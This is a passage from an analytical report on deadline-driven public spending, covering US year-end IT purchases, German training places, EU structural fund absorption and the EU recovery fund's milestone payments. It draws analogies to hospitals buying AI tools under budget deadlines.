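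The ratings also don't measure low-priority buying, the kind of waste that the model describes most directly. CIOs judge the risk that a project will miss its goals, based on factors such as the clarity of its requirements, the supervision of the contractor and the skills of the team. They don't judge whether the goals were worth the money, so a pointless system with a good manager can get full marks. The ministry in the worked example might score well on every one of its 0.6 projects. The low ratings are therefore better evidence of careless buying and management than of low-priority buying. The Dashboard also has no measure of harm, such as wrong decisions or leaked records.

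### The one agency that could keep its money

The exception for the Department of Justice lets it move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and similar projects. Its other money still expires, so researchers can compare spending with and without rollover inside the same department. They can also compare its IT spending with that of agencies that have no rollover.

| Share of spending committed in the last week | IT | Everything else |
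|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the year-end surge is 3.6 points larger for IT than for other spending, while at the Justice Department it is 5.9 points smaller. The 9.5-point difference is far too large to be chance. This is good evidence on timing, because anything peculiar to the Justice Department ought to affect its other purchases too, and those surge as they do at other agencies.

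Only one of the department's 15 projects on the Dashboard began in the last week of the fiscal year, and it had the highest rating of the 15. At other agencies, last-week projects scored 1.9 points below the rest on average. Liebman and Mahoney report that this contrast between the department and other agencies is statistically significant at the 1% level, but warn that it depends on one agency and a small number of contracts. Their warning should be stronger, because the department's one last-week project could have been good for any number of reasons, and the result would have reversed if it had been bad.

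### Late budgets and the 13% estimate

GAO blames part of the year-end surge on late budgets, and the average delay between 2000 and 2009 was about ten weeks. Liebman and Mahoney compared defence spending, for which Congress tends to pass the budget earlier, with other spending across years of longer and shorter delays. They estimate that a ten-week delay adds about one percentage point to the last week's share of the year's spending, from a base of about 9%. The estimate covers only six years and falls just short of conventional statistical significance. If it is right, late budgets account for about one of the seven points by which the last week exceeds an even pace. The estimate concerns only timing, so late budgets could still harm quality more than they shift spending, for instance if staff who don't know their budget put off planning.

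Liebman and Mahoney also used their model to estimate the value of letting agencies roll over unspent money. They chose the model's two unknown numbers, the rate at which the value of extra spending falls and the size of the surprises, so that a simulated agency reproduced the surge and the drop in ratings in the real data. When the simulated agency was allowed to keep its leftover money, it could do as much good as before with a budget 13% smaller. Much of the gain comes from avoiding the very worst purchases, so an agency doesn't need to be able to keep money for long. In the simulation, a four-month grace period brings 90% of the benefit, and a two-year budget brings 64%.

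The 13% is larger than the 8% in the worked example partly because rollover also helps early in the year, when an agency with savings can meet urgent needs without fear of running out. The 13% figure applies to an agency whose spending follows the pattern in the contract data, not to the whole federal budget, most of which goes to benefits, interest and wages that can't surge in September. The weaknesses of the ratings also affect the figure. The calculation assumes that a lower score from a CIO means lower value per dollar, which may not be true. It also assumes that officials never procrastinate and that Congress keeps its promise to leave the savings alone.

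### A second look at the American data

Fichtner and Albanese, of the Mercatus Center, repeated the analysis with newer data and did not find the drop. Among 208 IT projects from budget years 2014 to 2017, the 57 that began in September, the last month of the budget year, had slightly better ratings from CIOs than the rest (4.11 against 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5). Starting in September had almost no link to cost overruns or delays. Fichtner and Albanese also looked at about 30,000 contracts at the departments of Energy and State and found almost no connection between signing in September and the use of competitive bidding or the number of bidders.

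There are several reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Fichtner and Albanese compared the last month with the rest of the year, but the rush is worst in the last week. Liebman and Mahoney had found only a moderate drop in quality for the last month. Fichtner and Albanese also calculated simple correlations, without adjusting for agency or type of project, and gave small and large projects equal weight. Some records are plainly wrong. One lists a cost variance of minus 86 million per cent, and 383 State Department contracts supposedly had exactly 999 bidders. Errors on this scale can hide a real relationship. Fichtner and Albanese make only modest claims for their result and suggest that others repeat the work over shorter periods and with regression analysis.

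The null result still matters because the original finding comes from a single download in 2010, and the estimates shrink when expensive projects no longer get extra weight. In a second download from the same website, unweighted estimates show no difference or a small one in the opposite direction. A few large year-end projects probably went badly wrong, while the effect on ordinary ones is modest and uncertain.

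### Surges elsewhere

Year-end surges are common outside Washington. Fichtner and Michel (2016), in *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending*, cite reports from Canada, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The UK's central government spent on average 9.5% of its money in the last month of the year, compared with the 8.3% that even spending would give. The surge in the American contract data is much larger, but the two aren't comparable because the British figure covers government funds in general. In Missouri, the state auditor found that various agencies had spent more than a quarter of their general revenue money in the last two months of the year. Some of the goods then sat in storage. Unused goods are a more telling sign of waste than the date on a contract, and the equivalent in software is a licence that nobody activates.

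Some experts doubt that expiring budgets are to blame for year-end surges. Fred Thompson of Willamette University says it is an urban legend that agencies spend for fear of future cuts, because officials draw up next year's budget long before anyone knows what is left of this year's. That is a fair objection to that explanation, but it doesn't apply to the model, in which losing the money is reason enough to spend it. He adds that Canada and American states have surges too, so federal rules can't be the only cause. This point is weaker, since most states also have expiring budgets. Canada is harder to explain, because it allows agencies to carry over up to 5% of their budgets, yet in 2012 the minister responsible was still complaining about "March Madness". A small allowance evidently doesn't end the rush.

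Robert Behn of Harvard argues that a year-end surge in spending may be best for society, because a prudent manager holds money back in case of bad luck and spends it once the danger has passed. Liebman and Mahoney would agree that holding money back is prudent, but they differ with Behn over what happens to it afterwards.

The accounting researcher Ramji Balakrishnan and colleagues studied US Army hospitals that depend entirely on money from Congress. Fichtner and Michel report that the study partly confirmed that these hospitals spend more at the end of the year. But in a 2010 interview for Federal News Network's *Study*, Balakrishnan said that the horror stories about year-end waste are not really accurate.

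The available evidence on development lending is about haste in general. Kilby (2025), in a study of politics and World Bank projects, draws on his earlier finding that projects turn out worse when the Bank rushes their preparation to approve them sooner. The pressure to rush was political, so the finding is only weak evidence on whether loans fare worse when the Bank approves them just before its own books close. But it supports the link between short preparation and poor outcomes, and any deadline effect on AI would depend on that link.

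### Training places that had to be filled

*End-of-Year Spending and the Long-Run Employment Effects of Training Programs* (Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons, 2016) is unusual because it measures a result instead of relying on an official's opinion. In the 1980s and early 1990s, West Germany's 142 local employment offices received money to send unemployed people on courses, which ranged from a few weeks of job-search advice to full retraining of up to three years. Offices had an incentive to spend all of this money because they couldn't carry it into the next year or use it for anything else, and because their next budget depended mainly on what they had spent.

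The researchers estimated how much money each office had left at mid-year. They predicted how many people it had planned to enrol, using the three previous years and changes in the national training budget, and subtracted the number it had enrolled by the end of June. They then compared the remainder with that of all other offices. Offices with a lot of money left enrolled more people after the summer holidays. One unemployed person might therefore get a place in September while a similar person did not, only because their local offices had started the year differently. This is close to a lottery, and the researchers used it to separate the effect of a course from the qualities of the people who take one.

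Training did not improve the job prospects of people who got a place only because the office had money to use up, although the researchers followed their employment for up to ten years. Across all participants, training raised the chance of being in work years later by an average of 12 percentage points.

Whether an office has money left is not entirely random. It may have a surplus because local employers are hiring and few people need training, which would also affect who finds a job later. Fitzenberger and colleagues therefore adjust for monthly local unemployment, lasting differences between regions and each office's surplus in the previous year. Even then, part of the difference would probably appear without a deadline, because when an office fills its most suitable places first, additional places do less good at any time of year. But the expiring budget pushed offices to keep enrolling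 people past the point where it helped.

That makes the German result more like the ministry's 0.6 projects than a case of skipped checks. The researchers attribute the difference to a worse fit between person and course, not to worse courses. The same could happen with an AI tool that works well. A hospital with plenty of radiologists and a few weeks left in its budget year may buy X-ray-reading software that its patients hardly need, and testing the software's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

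## Is the trouble the deadline or the capacity to spend? EU structural funds

Studies of year-end spending mostly compare purchases within one country's offices, which makes it hard to tell why some offices cope with a deadline better than others. EU structural funds are more useful for that question because regions with very different administrations spend the money under nearly the same deadlines. The evidence covers roads, sewers, training and business grants, and none of it is specific to AI.

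### A date for every year's money

The EU plans its structural funds in seven-year periods and fixes each country's share in advance. Countries divide their shares among operational programmes, each covering a region or a theme such as the environment. In the 2007 to 2013 period the normal rule was N+2, which gave programmes two years to claim the money reserved for each year.

A programme that had accounted for only €80 million of its €100 million allocation for 2010 by the end of 2012 lost the other €20 million. The last allocation was for 2013, so towns and companies had to pay their bills by 31 December 2015 for the spending to count. Governments then had until 31 March 2017 to submit the final accounts. Fifteen countries, most of them newer members, had three years instead of two for some of their allocations, and every country has had three since 2014.

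Programmes lost much of this time before they began. According to *Die Maßnahmen der Kommission und der Mitgliedstaaten* (2018), the full version of the European Court of Auditors' audit by Grethen's team, EU legislators adopted the 2007 to 2013 rules about six months before the period opened, but the 2014 to 2020 rules only two weeks before. A programme can't draw EU money until the Commission has approved it. The Commission had approved 95% of programmes by the end of 2007, but only 56% by the end of 2014. The EU had also given most governments six extra months to spend the previous period's money, which held up the new programmes. At the end of 2013, with two years left, the Commission had paid out less than two-thirds of the 2007 to 2013 money.

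The Commission disputes how much the late start matters. It told the auditors that late programmes can catch up, and that whether the deadline is two years or three makes far more difference. It thought the extra year after 2014, together with larger advances, gave governments less reason to send in claims quickly. So a longer deadline probably slows spending. The Commission offered no evidence on whether the slower spending was better.

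### The last year

In November 2014, 13 months before the deadline, the Commission set up a task force of its officials to help eight countries that risked losing money. They drew up action plans with the national authorities and advised on ways to use more of the money within the rules. The table covers six of the countries, because the auditors did not consider Croatia and Slovenia comparable. The last column is calculated from the auditors' figures.

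| Country | Paid by December 2014 | Paid by December 2015 | Share of the remaining money paid in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 61.7% | 87.6% | 68% |
| Bulgaria | 68.0% | 87.5% | 61% |
| Czech Republic | 64.4% | 85.3% | 59% |
| Hungary | 76.1% | 88.4% | 51% |
| Italy | 63.8% | 79.9% | 44% |
| Romania | 62.1% | 77.0% | 39% |
| Whole EU | about 77% | almost 90% | about 55% |

At an even pace over the nine years from 2007 to 2015, a country would draw about 11% of its money a year, but Slovakia drew 26% in a single year. The auditors think the task force achieved a lot. However, the EU as a whole drew more than half of its remaining money in 2015, and three of the six countries the task force helped drew a smaller share than that. The approaching deadline therefore probably explains much of the faster spending. The countries the auditors visited called the task force helpful, though the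 Czech Republic and Hungary said it came too late, since they had already taken measures of their own.

By early 2018 the Commission had paid out 97.2% of the money, and it was satisfied. It estimated that countries had lost only about €5 billion of the €10 billion to €13 billion at risk at the end of 2014. The auditors were less satisfied, because the task force's guidance to governments covered how to use the money and obey the rules, but not how to spend it sensibly. The Commission answered that it had seen no need to pay special attention to results because the measures stayed within each programme's existing goals.

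### How to spend more without building more

A government that is behind on spending its EU funds can finish projects faster or change which costs it charges to the EU. The auditors examined 20 programmes in seven countries and found a good deal of the latter.

Governments' most common step was to rewrite programmes to move money from slow projects to fast ones. They rewrote 19 of the 20 programmes more than once, and in eight of them two versions came less than five months apart. Hungary's environment and energy programme shows the risk. Officials raised the EU money for energy efficiency from €131 million to €643 million because those projects were quicker. They had cut the target for energy savings from 11 petajoules a year to 2.7 in 2012, and they did not raise it when more money arrived later. The Commission replied that early projects had shown the old target to be far too high, and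 that the programme ended up saving at least 4.6 petajoules.

On these figures, Hungary got less than half of the planned saving with almost five times the planned money. Much of that gap comes from a bad forecast in 2007, which a deadline eight years away can't explain. But because officials left the target unchanged, nobody had a measure of what the extra half a billion euros should achieve. Rewriting a plan is not a fault in itself, since, as the Commission says, needs change over a programme that lasts nearly ten years.

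Some governments raised the EU's share of each bill. If a programme has €100 million of EU money and the EU pays half, the country adds €100 million and the projects are worth €200 million. At an EU share of 75%, the country adds only €33 million and the projects are worth €133 million. The new rate also covers bills the country has already sent in, so the programme's absorption rate can jump without any new building. Eight of the 20 programmes did this, and together they cut planned national contributions by €4.8 billion, of which Sicily accounted for almost €2.2 billion. Five programmes began to count private firms' spending as part of the national contribution, which also brings in EU money without adding projects. The Commission pointed out that governments were short of money after the financial crisis, and that these changes kept the programmes going.

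Governments could also split a large project into two phases and charge the second to the next seven-year period. Nine programmes did so, which reduced the risk of losing €4.5 billion. This is probably the least harmful of the techniques, since the builders get more time and nobody has to skip a step. But the next period then starts with part of its money already promised to old projects.

Italian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities charged the EU for projects that their national budgets had already started or finished. The auditors counted about €1 billion of such spending in the countries they visited and think the total across the EU was much higher. Most of these projects would probably have gone ahead anyway, so the EU money added little. In Romania, officials moved €110 million within a programme to a heading that covered the old projects. Mistakes were also more common, because officials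 had often chosen the projects without EU rules in mind. The auditors rejected almost 30% of the cost of one sewer project in Campania because a change to the contract broke the rules. Since 2014 the EU has refused to fund projects that were complete before anyone applied for the grant.

Another option was to pay money into a fund that lends to businesses and claim it from the EU before the fund had lent it to anyone. The Commission gave these funds until March 2017 to pass the money on. Even then, about €0.9 billion of €11.3 billion had not reached any borrower, though the fund managers had collected fees for looking after it.

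Paying suppliers in advance is the technique that would transfer most easily to software. According to the Commission, advances are usually 10% to 40% of a contract's value. The Czech environment programme allowed 90% in 2014 and 2015, and 100% after November 2015, although officials said they would not certify the full sum without proof that the bills had been settled. Suppliers then had until March 2017 to do the work. The auditors warned that officials facing a cut-off may choose projects that can spend money quickly, and that inspectors have less time to check bills that arrive just before it. A buyer who has paid in full also has little leverage over a supplier whose work is poor.

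The Commission said it knew of no case in which advance payments led to the choice of a bad project. This is weak evidence, because governments did not have to report advance payments to the Commission.

A hospital that is late in spending an AI grant could use several of these methods without breaking a rule. For example, it could charge the grant for software it already has, or buy a five-year licence and pay for it up front. Either would make its absorption rate look good. The auditors did not establish whether such purchases turn out worse. They documented risks, but did not follow late projects to see how they performed or compare them with early ones.

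### More haste, fewer errors

The auditors checked whether the rush to spend made officials break more rules. They estimated that at least 11% of the money paid out in 2007 and 2008 for the 2000 to 2006 programmes was paid in breach of the rules. For the 2007 to 2013 programmes, the error rate was lower in every year from 2011 to 2016, with a best estimate of 4.8% for 2016 and a lower limit of 3.1%. They found individual errors caused by the pressure to spend, such as the sewer project in Campania, but concluded that better national controls and the Commission's readiness to suspend payments had outweighed them.

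This comparison supports the capacity view more than it first appears to. In 2007 and 2008 the older money was also running out, so the auditors were comparing two end-of-period rushes, and controls had improved between them. But the comparison covers only two periods, and the error rate measures rule-breaking, not performance.

### Where the grants produced growth

Economists have also studied capacity by looking for the places where EU grants make regions richer. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2012), in *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth and Investment Effects of Regional Transfers*, used an eligibility rule that works almost like an experiment. The EU gave its largest regional grants, known as Objective 1, to regions with income per head below 75% of the EU average. Regions at 74% and 76% are much alike, but only the poorer one qualifies. If regions just below the line then grow faster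 than those just above it, the grant is the most likely reason. The EU departed from the rule in about 7% of cases, sometimes because a government had bargained for an exception. The researchers corrected for this by using eligibility under the rule to isolate the effect of the grants.

The study used data on 186 to 251 regions in each of three periods between 1989 and 2006. It measured skills by the share of workers with at least an upper-secondary education, and quality of government by a survey in which 34,000 people rated schools, health care and law enforcement in their region for quality, fairness and corruption.

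| Regions | Effect of the grants on yearly growth in income per head |
|---|---|
| Above-average government | +2.4 percentage points |
| Below-average government | No effect distinguishable from zero |
| Above-average skills | +1.1 percentage points |
| Below-average skills | +0.2 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero |

In regions with above-average government quality, the grants also raised investment per head by about 34%. In the others, the estimate for investment was negative. When the researchers let the effect vary smoothly with skills and government quality instead of splitting the regions into two groups, they could be reasonably confident of faster growth in only about 30% of regions, and of higher investment in about 21%. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2013) give the same shares in the journal version. In a 2015 policy briefing, *Regional transfers in Europe*, they advised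 governments to concentrate on recipients' ability to use the money.

The 75% line gives good grounds for thinking that the grants caused the extra growth. The evidence that good government caused the difference between regions is weaker, because a region with honest officials may also have better banks or universities. The government survey also dates from 2009, after the grants, and people in a region that has done well may think better of their officials. Becker and colleagues got similar results with measures built from older surveys, which reduces the timing problem but doesn't rule out the influence of banks or universities.

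Their idea of absorptive capacity is also broader than the one that matters for a hospital. The skills figure covers everyone who works in the region, including people who have nothing to do with grants. A well-educated region will probably benefit more from a new road, but we can't tell from its education level whether its road department ran a good tender.

Rodríguez-Pose and Garcilazo (2015), in *Quality of government and the returns of investment*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing each of 169 regions with itself from 1996 to 2007 after removing changes that affected all regions in the same year. EU money and good government were both associated with faster growth, but above a certain level of spending, the quality of government mattered most for the return on investment. In many of the regions that receive the bulk of the funds, they expect extra money to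 bring a marginal gain at best unless government improves greatly. The regional surveys of government began only around 2010, so the year-to-year changes in this study must come largely from the World Bank's national indicators, which are a poor guide to any one regional office.

Part of the difference seems to come from the choice of project. *Government quality and the economic returns of transport infrastructure investment* finds that where institutions were weak, motorways brought significantly lower returns than more modest roads, although governments preferred to build them. A weak health authority might likewise prefer a prominent AI project to a dull but useful one, with or without a deadline.

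Barbero Jiménez, Christensen and colleagues calculate in *Improving Government Quality in the Regions of the EU* that a 5% improvement in government quality across EU regions would raise the effect of the structural funds by up to 7% in the short run. They put an estimated link between government quality and growth into a model of the whole economy, so the figure depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

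### Who spends on time and who delivers

In *Evaluating the Determinants of EU Funds Absorption*, Incaltarau, Pascariu and Surubaru studied 27 countries from 2007 to 2015. They found that government effectiveness and the diversion of public money both significantly affected how much EU funding a country absorbed. To their surprise, neither a country's own financial resources nor its degree of political decentralisation was decisive. They recommend stronger administration and action against corruption.

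Absorption alone can't settle the question, because a region can raise it with the techniques the auditors described. Mendez and Bachtler (2022), in *The quality of government and administrative performance*, therefore measured three things in 173 regions: how much of its money a programme had drawn, how much of its spending broke the rules, and how far it had met its own targets. Regions where citizens rated public services more highly did better on all three. This is the study Bachtrögler-Unger cites on weaker administrations.

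This is the closest evidence on who spends well under a deadline, but the measures have problems. The targets are mostly for outputs, such as kilometres of road or firms assisted, and each programme sets its own. The Hungarian case shows how far a government can lower a target. Citizens were rating schools, hospitals and the police, and may know nothing about the office that handles EU grants. Mendez and Bachtler also used 2013 as their benchmark year, two years before the final date, which leaves out most of the final rush to spend.

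*Administrative capacity or quality of political governance* attributes the different records of Bulgaria and Romania in using EU funds between 2007 and 2013 partly to politics, which influenced how each country built up its administrative capacity. A ministry that replaces its experienced staff after every election will lack capacity however long its deadlines are.

Corruption could produce the same pattern as incompetence. An official who wants to favour a friend's company can do so more easily when everyone is in a hurry, since few people will object to a short tender period or a single bidder. The regional studies can't detect this because they measure corruption through surveys and national indices, which don't separate early contracts from late ones. Researchers could test for it better with contract records, by comparing how often tenders drew only one bid near the final date and at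 other times, separately for well-run and badly run regions. Even then, a single bid might result from haste rather than corruption.

### What a comparison of regions leaves out

Every region in these studies had a deadline. If the deadline lowers the value of projects by the same amount everywhere, a comparison between regions won't show the damage. If it does more damage where staff are few, that damage will appear in the regressions as an effect of weak government. So the capacity view predicts that well-run regions get more from their money, but that finding is also compatible with a harmful deadline.

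A change in EU rules allows a better test. Italy and Spain had two years to claim each slice of their money in the 2007 to 2013 period, while Romania and Poland had three for some of theirs. From 2014 all four had three. Researchers could check whether projects then improved more in Italy and Spain than in Romania and Poland. None of the studies above does this, and the pandemic would complicate the comparison. The absorption figures show no sign of a large effect from extra time. At the end of 2014 Italy had drawn 63.8% of its money and Romania 62.1%, despite Romania's extra time on some slices. But Romania had joined the EU only in 2007 and might have been further behind without the extra time.

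### The same squeeze since 2014

Spending in the 2014 to 2020 period was slow from the start. By March 2018 governments had submitted accounts for only about 5% of the money. The auditors expected trouble at the end of the period, but the Commission thought that spending would catch up with the earlier pace.

During the pandemic, the EU gave every country additional money to use by 2023 and let countries claim the full cost of a project, without the usual national contribution. A European Court of Auditors report on these measures found that the new money added to the pressure to spend. The extra planning also gave the offices more work and contributed to the delayed start of the 2021 to 2027 programmes. In its review of the 2014 to 2020 period, the European Court of Auditors (2024) again blamed a late start and additional funding for the pressure on some countries.

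According to Economic.bg's *EU Cohesion Policy*, countries had used between 74% (Spain) and 100% (Hungary, Cyprus, Lithuania and Estonia) of their money by the end of 2023, the last year for spending it. Nine years earlier, Hungary had needed the task force. Its administration may have improved, or it may have become better at claiming funds, and the spending rate would be the same either way.

The auditors have attributed recent errors both to weak checks and to the deadline. Euronews (2024) reported in July that the error rate in regional spending had fallen from 6% to 4.8% between the two periods. Helga Berger, who led the audit, said the checks by governments and the Commission were not robust enough. In October the auditors announced that errors across the EU budget had reached 5.6% in 2023, with regional spending the main source. They linked the rise to governments rushing for "buckets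 of money" that had a time limit (Euronews, 2024). The jump in the final year is the best sign in the EU data that the deadline increased errors. But in 2023 governments also had extra money, looser terms on national contributions and a second set of programmes for the same staff to launch. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors and the European Commission at odds about error rate* adds that the auditors did not examine whether the waiver raised the error rate.

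The EU eased the closing dates, giving governments until July 2025 to submit their last claims and until February 2026 for the closing documents, but the rules for the next period came late. The Commission proposed the rules for 2021 to 2027 in May 2018, about as early as the auditors wanted, but Parliament and the Council adopted them only in June 2021. For several years, offices had to close old programmes, open new ones and spend money from the recovery fund at the same time. The Market for Ideas' *Romania's EU Funds Absorption* (2026) reports that Romania has become better at signing contracts and has simplified its procedures, but that high staff turnover and uneven skill in running tenders still limit how much money it can use.

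### How far the evidence favours capacity

The capacity view clearly has the better evidence on why some regions get more out of the same kind of grant. Better-governed regions tend to grow more, meet more of their targets and spend more of the money on time, and the gap that Becker and colleagues found is large. If grants to badly governed regions produce no detectable growth over a whole period, the waste can't all come from the last few months, and an extra year would probably not fix it.

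The studies of EU structural funds offer weaker evidence against the deadline itself than the American and German studies do. Those studies are a reason not to dismiss the deadline, because they found signs of a deadline effect even after allowing for differences between offices. The EU studies compared offices under roughly the same deadline and found that the office mattered, but they can't establish whether it mattered more than the deadline. They do suggest that a deadline will do the most harm where the capacity to spend is weakest. If an AI fund gives a large radiology department and a small rural clinic the same 18 months, the clinic is the greater concern, and an extra six months is unlikely to supply the person it lacks to test the software.

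## Does paying for milestones protect quality? The EU recovery fund

Under the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Commission paid governments for completing agreed milestones, whatever those had cost. A government that fell behind therefore couldn't catch up by finding more bills to send to Brussels, as a region can with structural funds. On the design view, paying this way should protect quality if the milestones are well chosen. The fund paid for home renovation, motorways, court reform and a great deal of government software, but very little of the evidence is about AI.

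### How the money moves

Each government wrote a plan of reforms and investments with dated steps. EU documents call a step a milestone if it is an event, such as the adoption of a law, and a target if it is a number, such as 231,000 renovated homes. Both release money in the same way. Once the Council had approved its plan, a government could submit up to two payment requests a year, with evidence that it had completed the steps due. The Commission has two months to check a request, and a committee of officials from all member states then gives its opinion before the Commission pays.

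The Commission and the government agree the payments in advance and don't adjust them to actual costs. If a government expected a hospital computer system to cost €10 million and gets it for €7 million, it still receives the full agreed payment. It therefore has a reason to look for savings, and it gains as much by cutting testing short as by running a better tender. In its 2026 audit of the fund's transparency, the European Court of Auditors examined four countries closely and found that most of the completed projects had cost less than planned. That could reflect good buying, cautious estimates or poorer work.

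The ten governments in that audit generally paid hospitals, towns and other recipients for costs they had incurred, rather than for reaching milestones. A hospital may therefore have to produce invoices by one date while its ministry needs proof of completion by another.

According to the European Commission's *Recovery and Resilience Facility Annual Report 2026* (2026), governments had to complete every step by 31 August 2026 and send in their last claims by 30 September, and the Commission must make the last payments by 31 December. Unlike in the structural funds, a fast project can't make up for a slow one.

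### A quarter of the steps in one month

In September 2026 the Commission received 21 final requests worth €105.4 billion, covering 1,539 milestones and targets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). The fund had almost 6,000 milestones and targets in total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery facility hits €450 billion milestone* (2026). Governments therefore claimed payment for about a quarter of them in the last month they could.

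This doesn't mean they did a quarter of the work in that month, because governments make two requests a year and a September claim can include a law passed in spring. Part of the rush was planned from the beginning. The European Court of Auditors found in its 2024 audit of delays that governments had scheduled 39% of all investments to finish in the fund's last eight months. The share was 62% in Italy and 70% in Poland. Delays then made the rush worse. Governments submitted 56% of their first payment requests on time, 27% of their second and 9.5% of their third.

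The Commission also had to hurry its checks. It planned to assess the final requests by 20 November, which meant checking about 30 milestones and targets a day, including weekends, for the requests that arrived in September. It had once spent six months on a Romanian request with a disputed milestone. The Commission announced its verdicts on Italy and Romania on 30 November, ten days late, and it is too soon to know whether the last checks were as careful as the earlier ones. The checks were imperfect even before the final rush. Apelblat (2026), in *The devil in the details*, reports that the auditors gave a qualified opinion on the €45.4 billion spent under the fund in 2025, meaning they found problems but not pervasive ones.

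### Why governments ran late

The 2024 audit covered 42 investments in Spain, Italy, Slovakia and Romania. The auditors picked large projects that were relatively far along, so the sample probably makes the fund look better than it is. They also surveyed the national offices that coordinate the plans, and 26 of the 27 replied.

Of these offices, 81% blamed delays on outside events such as inflation and shortages of materials, and 77% said planners had underestimated how long the work would take. Only 23% named administrative capacity, which seems to count against the capacity view, but all four countries the auditors visited had staffing problems. In May 2023 Romania's coordinating office still had fewer people than it said it needed. Italian authorities kept losing the staff they had recruited, and in Slovakia the audit authority had criticised staffing levels. Spain's parliament did not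 approve a reform to attract and keep civil servants until December 2023, almost three years after the fund began.

Offices may be reluctant to report their own weaknesses when asked what went wrong. Some also had less money to manage than others. About a third did not see capacity as a concern, mostly in countries whose share of the fund was small relative to their economy. By contrast, 14 countries had at least twice as much EU money to spend in 2021 to 2027 as in the previous seven years.

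The fund's rule on advance payments may help explain why planners got the timing wrong. A government could get up to 13% of its money in advance, but only if the Council approved its plan by the end of 2021. The fund had existed only since February of that year, so the rule rewarded quick planning. The Commission had asked governments to explain whether they had projects ready to start. The Spanish plan did so for only three of the ten investments in the sample, and it merely noted that readiness would be a criterion for choosing projects later. A ministry that has only months to plan before promising an AI tool in 20 hospitals will probably not have tested the tool on any of their patients.

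### Changing the milestone instead of missing it

A government that couldn't complete a step in time could ask to change its plan. Governments requested changes to 27 of the 42 investments in the sample, and the Commission accepted every request. The changes mainly lowered a target, postponed completion or dropped the project.

Some of these changes probably protected quality. Spain had promised to renovate 510,000 homes, but building materials became so expensive after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that fewer owners than expected wanted the work done. Spain cut the number to 410,000 and moved an interim target back by a year. Romania gave up a gas network that could also have carried hydrogen, because the technology and the legal rules were too uncertain for the timetable. Officials with an expiring budget would have had little to gain from scaling back or stopping a project.

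A government could use the same route for an AI tool that fails its local tests, if it can persuade the Commission that "objective circumstances" make the milestone unachievable. The regulation doesn't clearly define those circumstances, and the Commission gave examples only in February 2023. A hospital can't use this route alone, because it requires the involvement of the national government and the Council.

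Other changes made the step easier without improving the project. Italy had promised a set length of public transport lines in named metropolitan areas, but one of the projects was in a volcanic area and could not meet the fund's environmental rules. Italy asked to delete the reference to that location and to replace the target with a milestone for awarding the contract. The Commission agreed, so Italy needed only a signed contract instead of a finished line. The auditors wrote in 2026 that milestones and targets do not always capture the completion of a measure.

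### Checks that held up money

The Commission did sometimes check more than whether contracts had been signed. Romania had committed to install 300 megawatts of capacity in plants that produce both heat and electricity, and the first milestone was to sign the contracts. The government submitted contracts that it said covered 349 megawatts. The Commission suspended part of the payment because it was not convinced that the contracts had anything to do with the country's district heating needs, or that officials had properly checked the applications against the requirements of the call.

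The last requests went through the same kind of check. The table shows the Commission's preliminary verdicts on eight of them.

| Country | Milestones and targets in the last request | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 156 | 156 |
| Croatia | 153 | 150 |
| Hungary | 127 | 126 |
| Romania | 104 | 81 |
| Poland | 77 | 76 |
| Bulgaria | 59 | 53 |
| France | 27 | 27 |
| Germany | 27 | 27 |

The Brussels Times reported in 2026 that France and Germany finished their whole plans, worth €40.3 billion and €30.3 billion (*EU greenlights France’s last €6.1 billion under recovery scheme*; *EU approves Germany’s €6bn request, unlocking final funds for green revamp*; all articles cited in this paragraph are from The Brussels Times, 2026). Hungary, which made its first and last claim at once, missed only a milestone on tax rules (*Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*). Poland's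 one miss was due to unfinished ports for wind farms (*EU okays €12.7b for Poland but funds at risk over wind targets*). Croatia fell short on primary schools and on two milestones for a "robotaxi" service (*EU offers €2.67b to Croatia but questions linger over unmet milestones*). Bulgaria's six misses include anti-corruption reforms (*Bulgaria’s incomplete targets threaten final EU payout of €1.82b*).

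Romania accounts for 23 of the 34 misses in the table. They include replacing or upgrading hospital IT systems, according to ACTMedia's *European Commission partially approves Romania's PNRR final payment request* (2026). Romania has two months to contest the verdict, but the date for completing the work has passed.

The Romanian hospitals are the closest case in the fund's last round to a hospital launching an AI tool to meet a deadline. The terms worked better for taxpayers than an expiring budget, which would have required only signed contracts. It is harder to say whether they were good for patients, because a project manager who saw in June that a system was not ready still had a strong reason to switch it on by August. Some of the projects that missed the deadline may have had more careful managers.

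### Money paid before the hard part

In 2024 the auditors saw a risk that governments would leave many projects unfinished, partly because so much of the money was paid early. By the end of 2023 the Commission had paid out 37% of the fund for 19% of the milestones and targets. Portugal's last two payment requests were due to bring in 18% of its money but required 45% of its milestones and targets. Early milestones were often easy, such as publishing a tender or choosing projects, and the late ones required finishing the work.

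Suppose a government receives €80 million for signing contracts and €20 million for a running system. If the last stage will cost €30 million and the government cares only about the EU's money, it is better off stopping. Under the fund's rules, the Commission can't reclaim the €80 million. The auditors recommended that any future fund of this kind allow such payments to be recovered. Apelblat (2026) notes in *EU’s new budget* that the proposed EU budget for 2028 to 2034 copies the fund's payment model.

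Most governments do not seem to have stopped early. The eight in the table met 696 of 730 milestones and targets, or 95%. They probably cared about the projects and wanted to avoid the embarrassment of leaving them half done. But they were measured against revised plans, so a doubtful project dropped in 2025, as the Commission urged, did not count as missed in 2026. The 95% is good evidence that governments delivered what was left in their plans, but weaker evidence that they delivered what they first promised.

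### A portal that companies couldn't use yet

A country can also complete a step before the public gets anything new from it. Romania's plan included a single online portal for industrial licences, to spare companies months of going from office to office. In October 2026 the interim minister responsible, Irineu Darau, listed it among the objectives achieved, according to ACTMedia's *Largest share of funding from National Recovery and Resilience Plan* (2026). The supplier had delivered the platform and the Industrial Licensing Office could use it, but he added that over the coming months it "must actually be put to use and opened to the public". The portal is not among the main shortcomings the Commission named in its verdict on Romania.

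The working portal is an output. The result would be quicker licences, which companies can't get through the portal until it opens to them. Opening a new system to staff first is a sensible way to find its faults, and it would also be sensible for a hospital's AI tool. But the fund's last date passed before companies could use the portal, so the EU has no further payment with which to encourage its opening, and the next minister may have other priorities.

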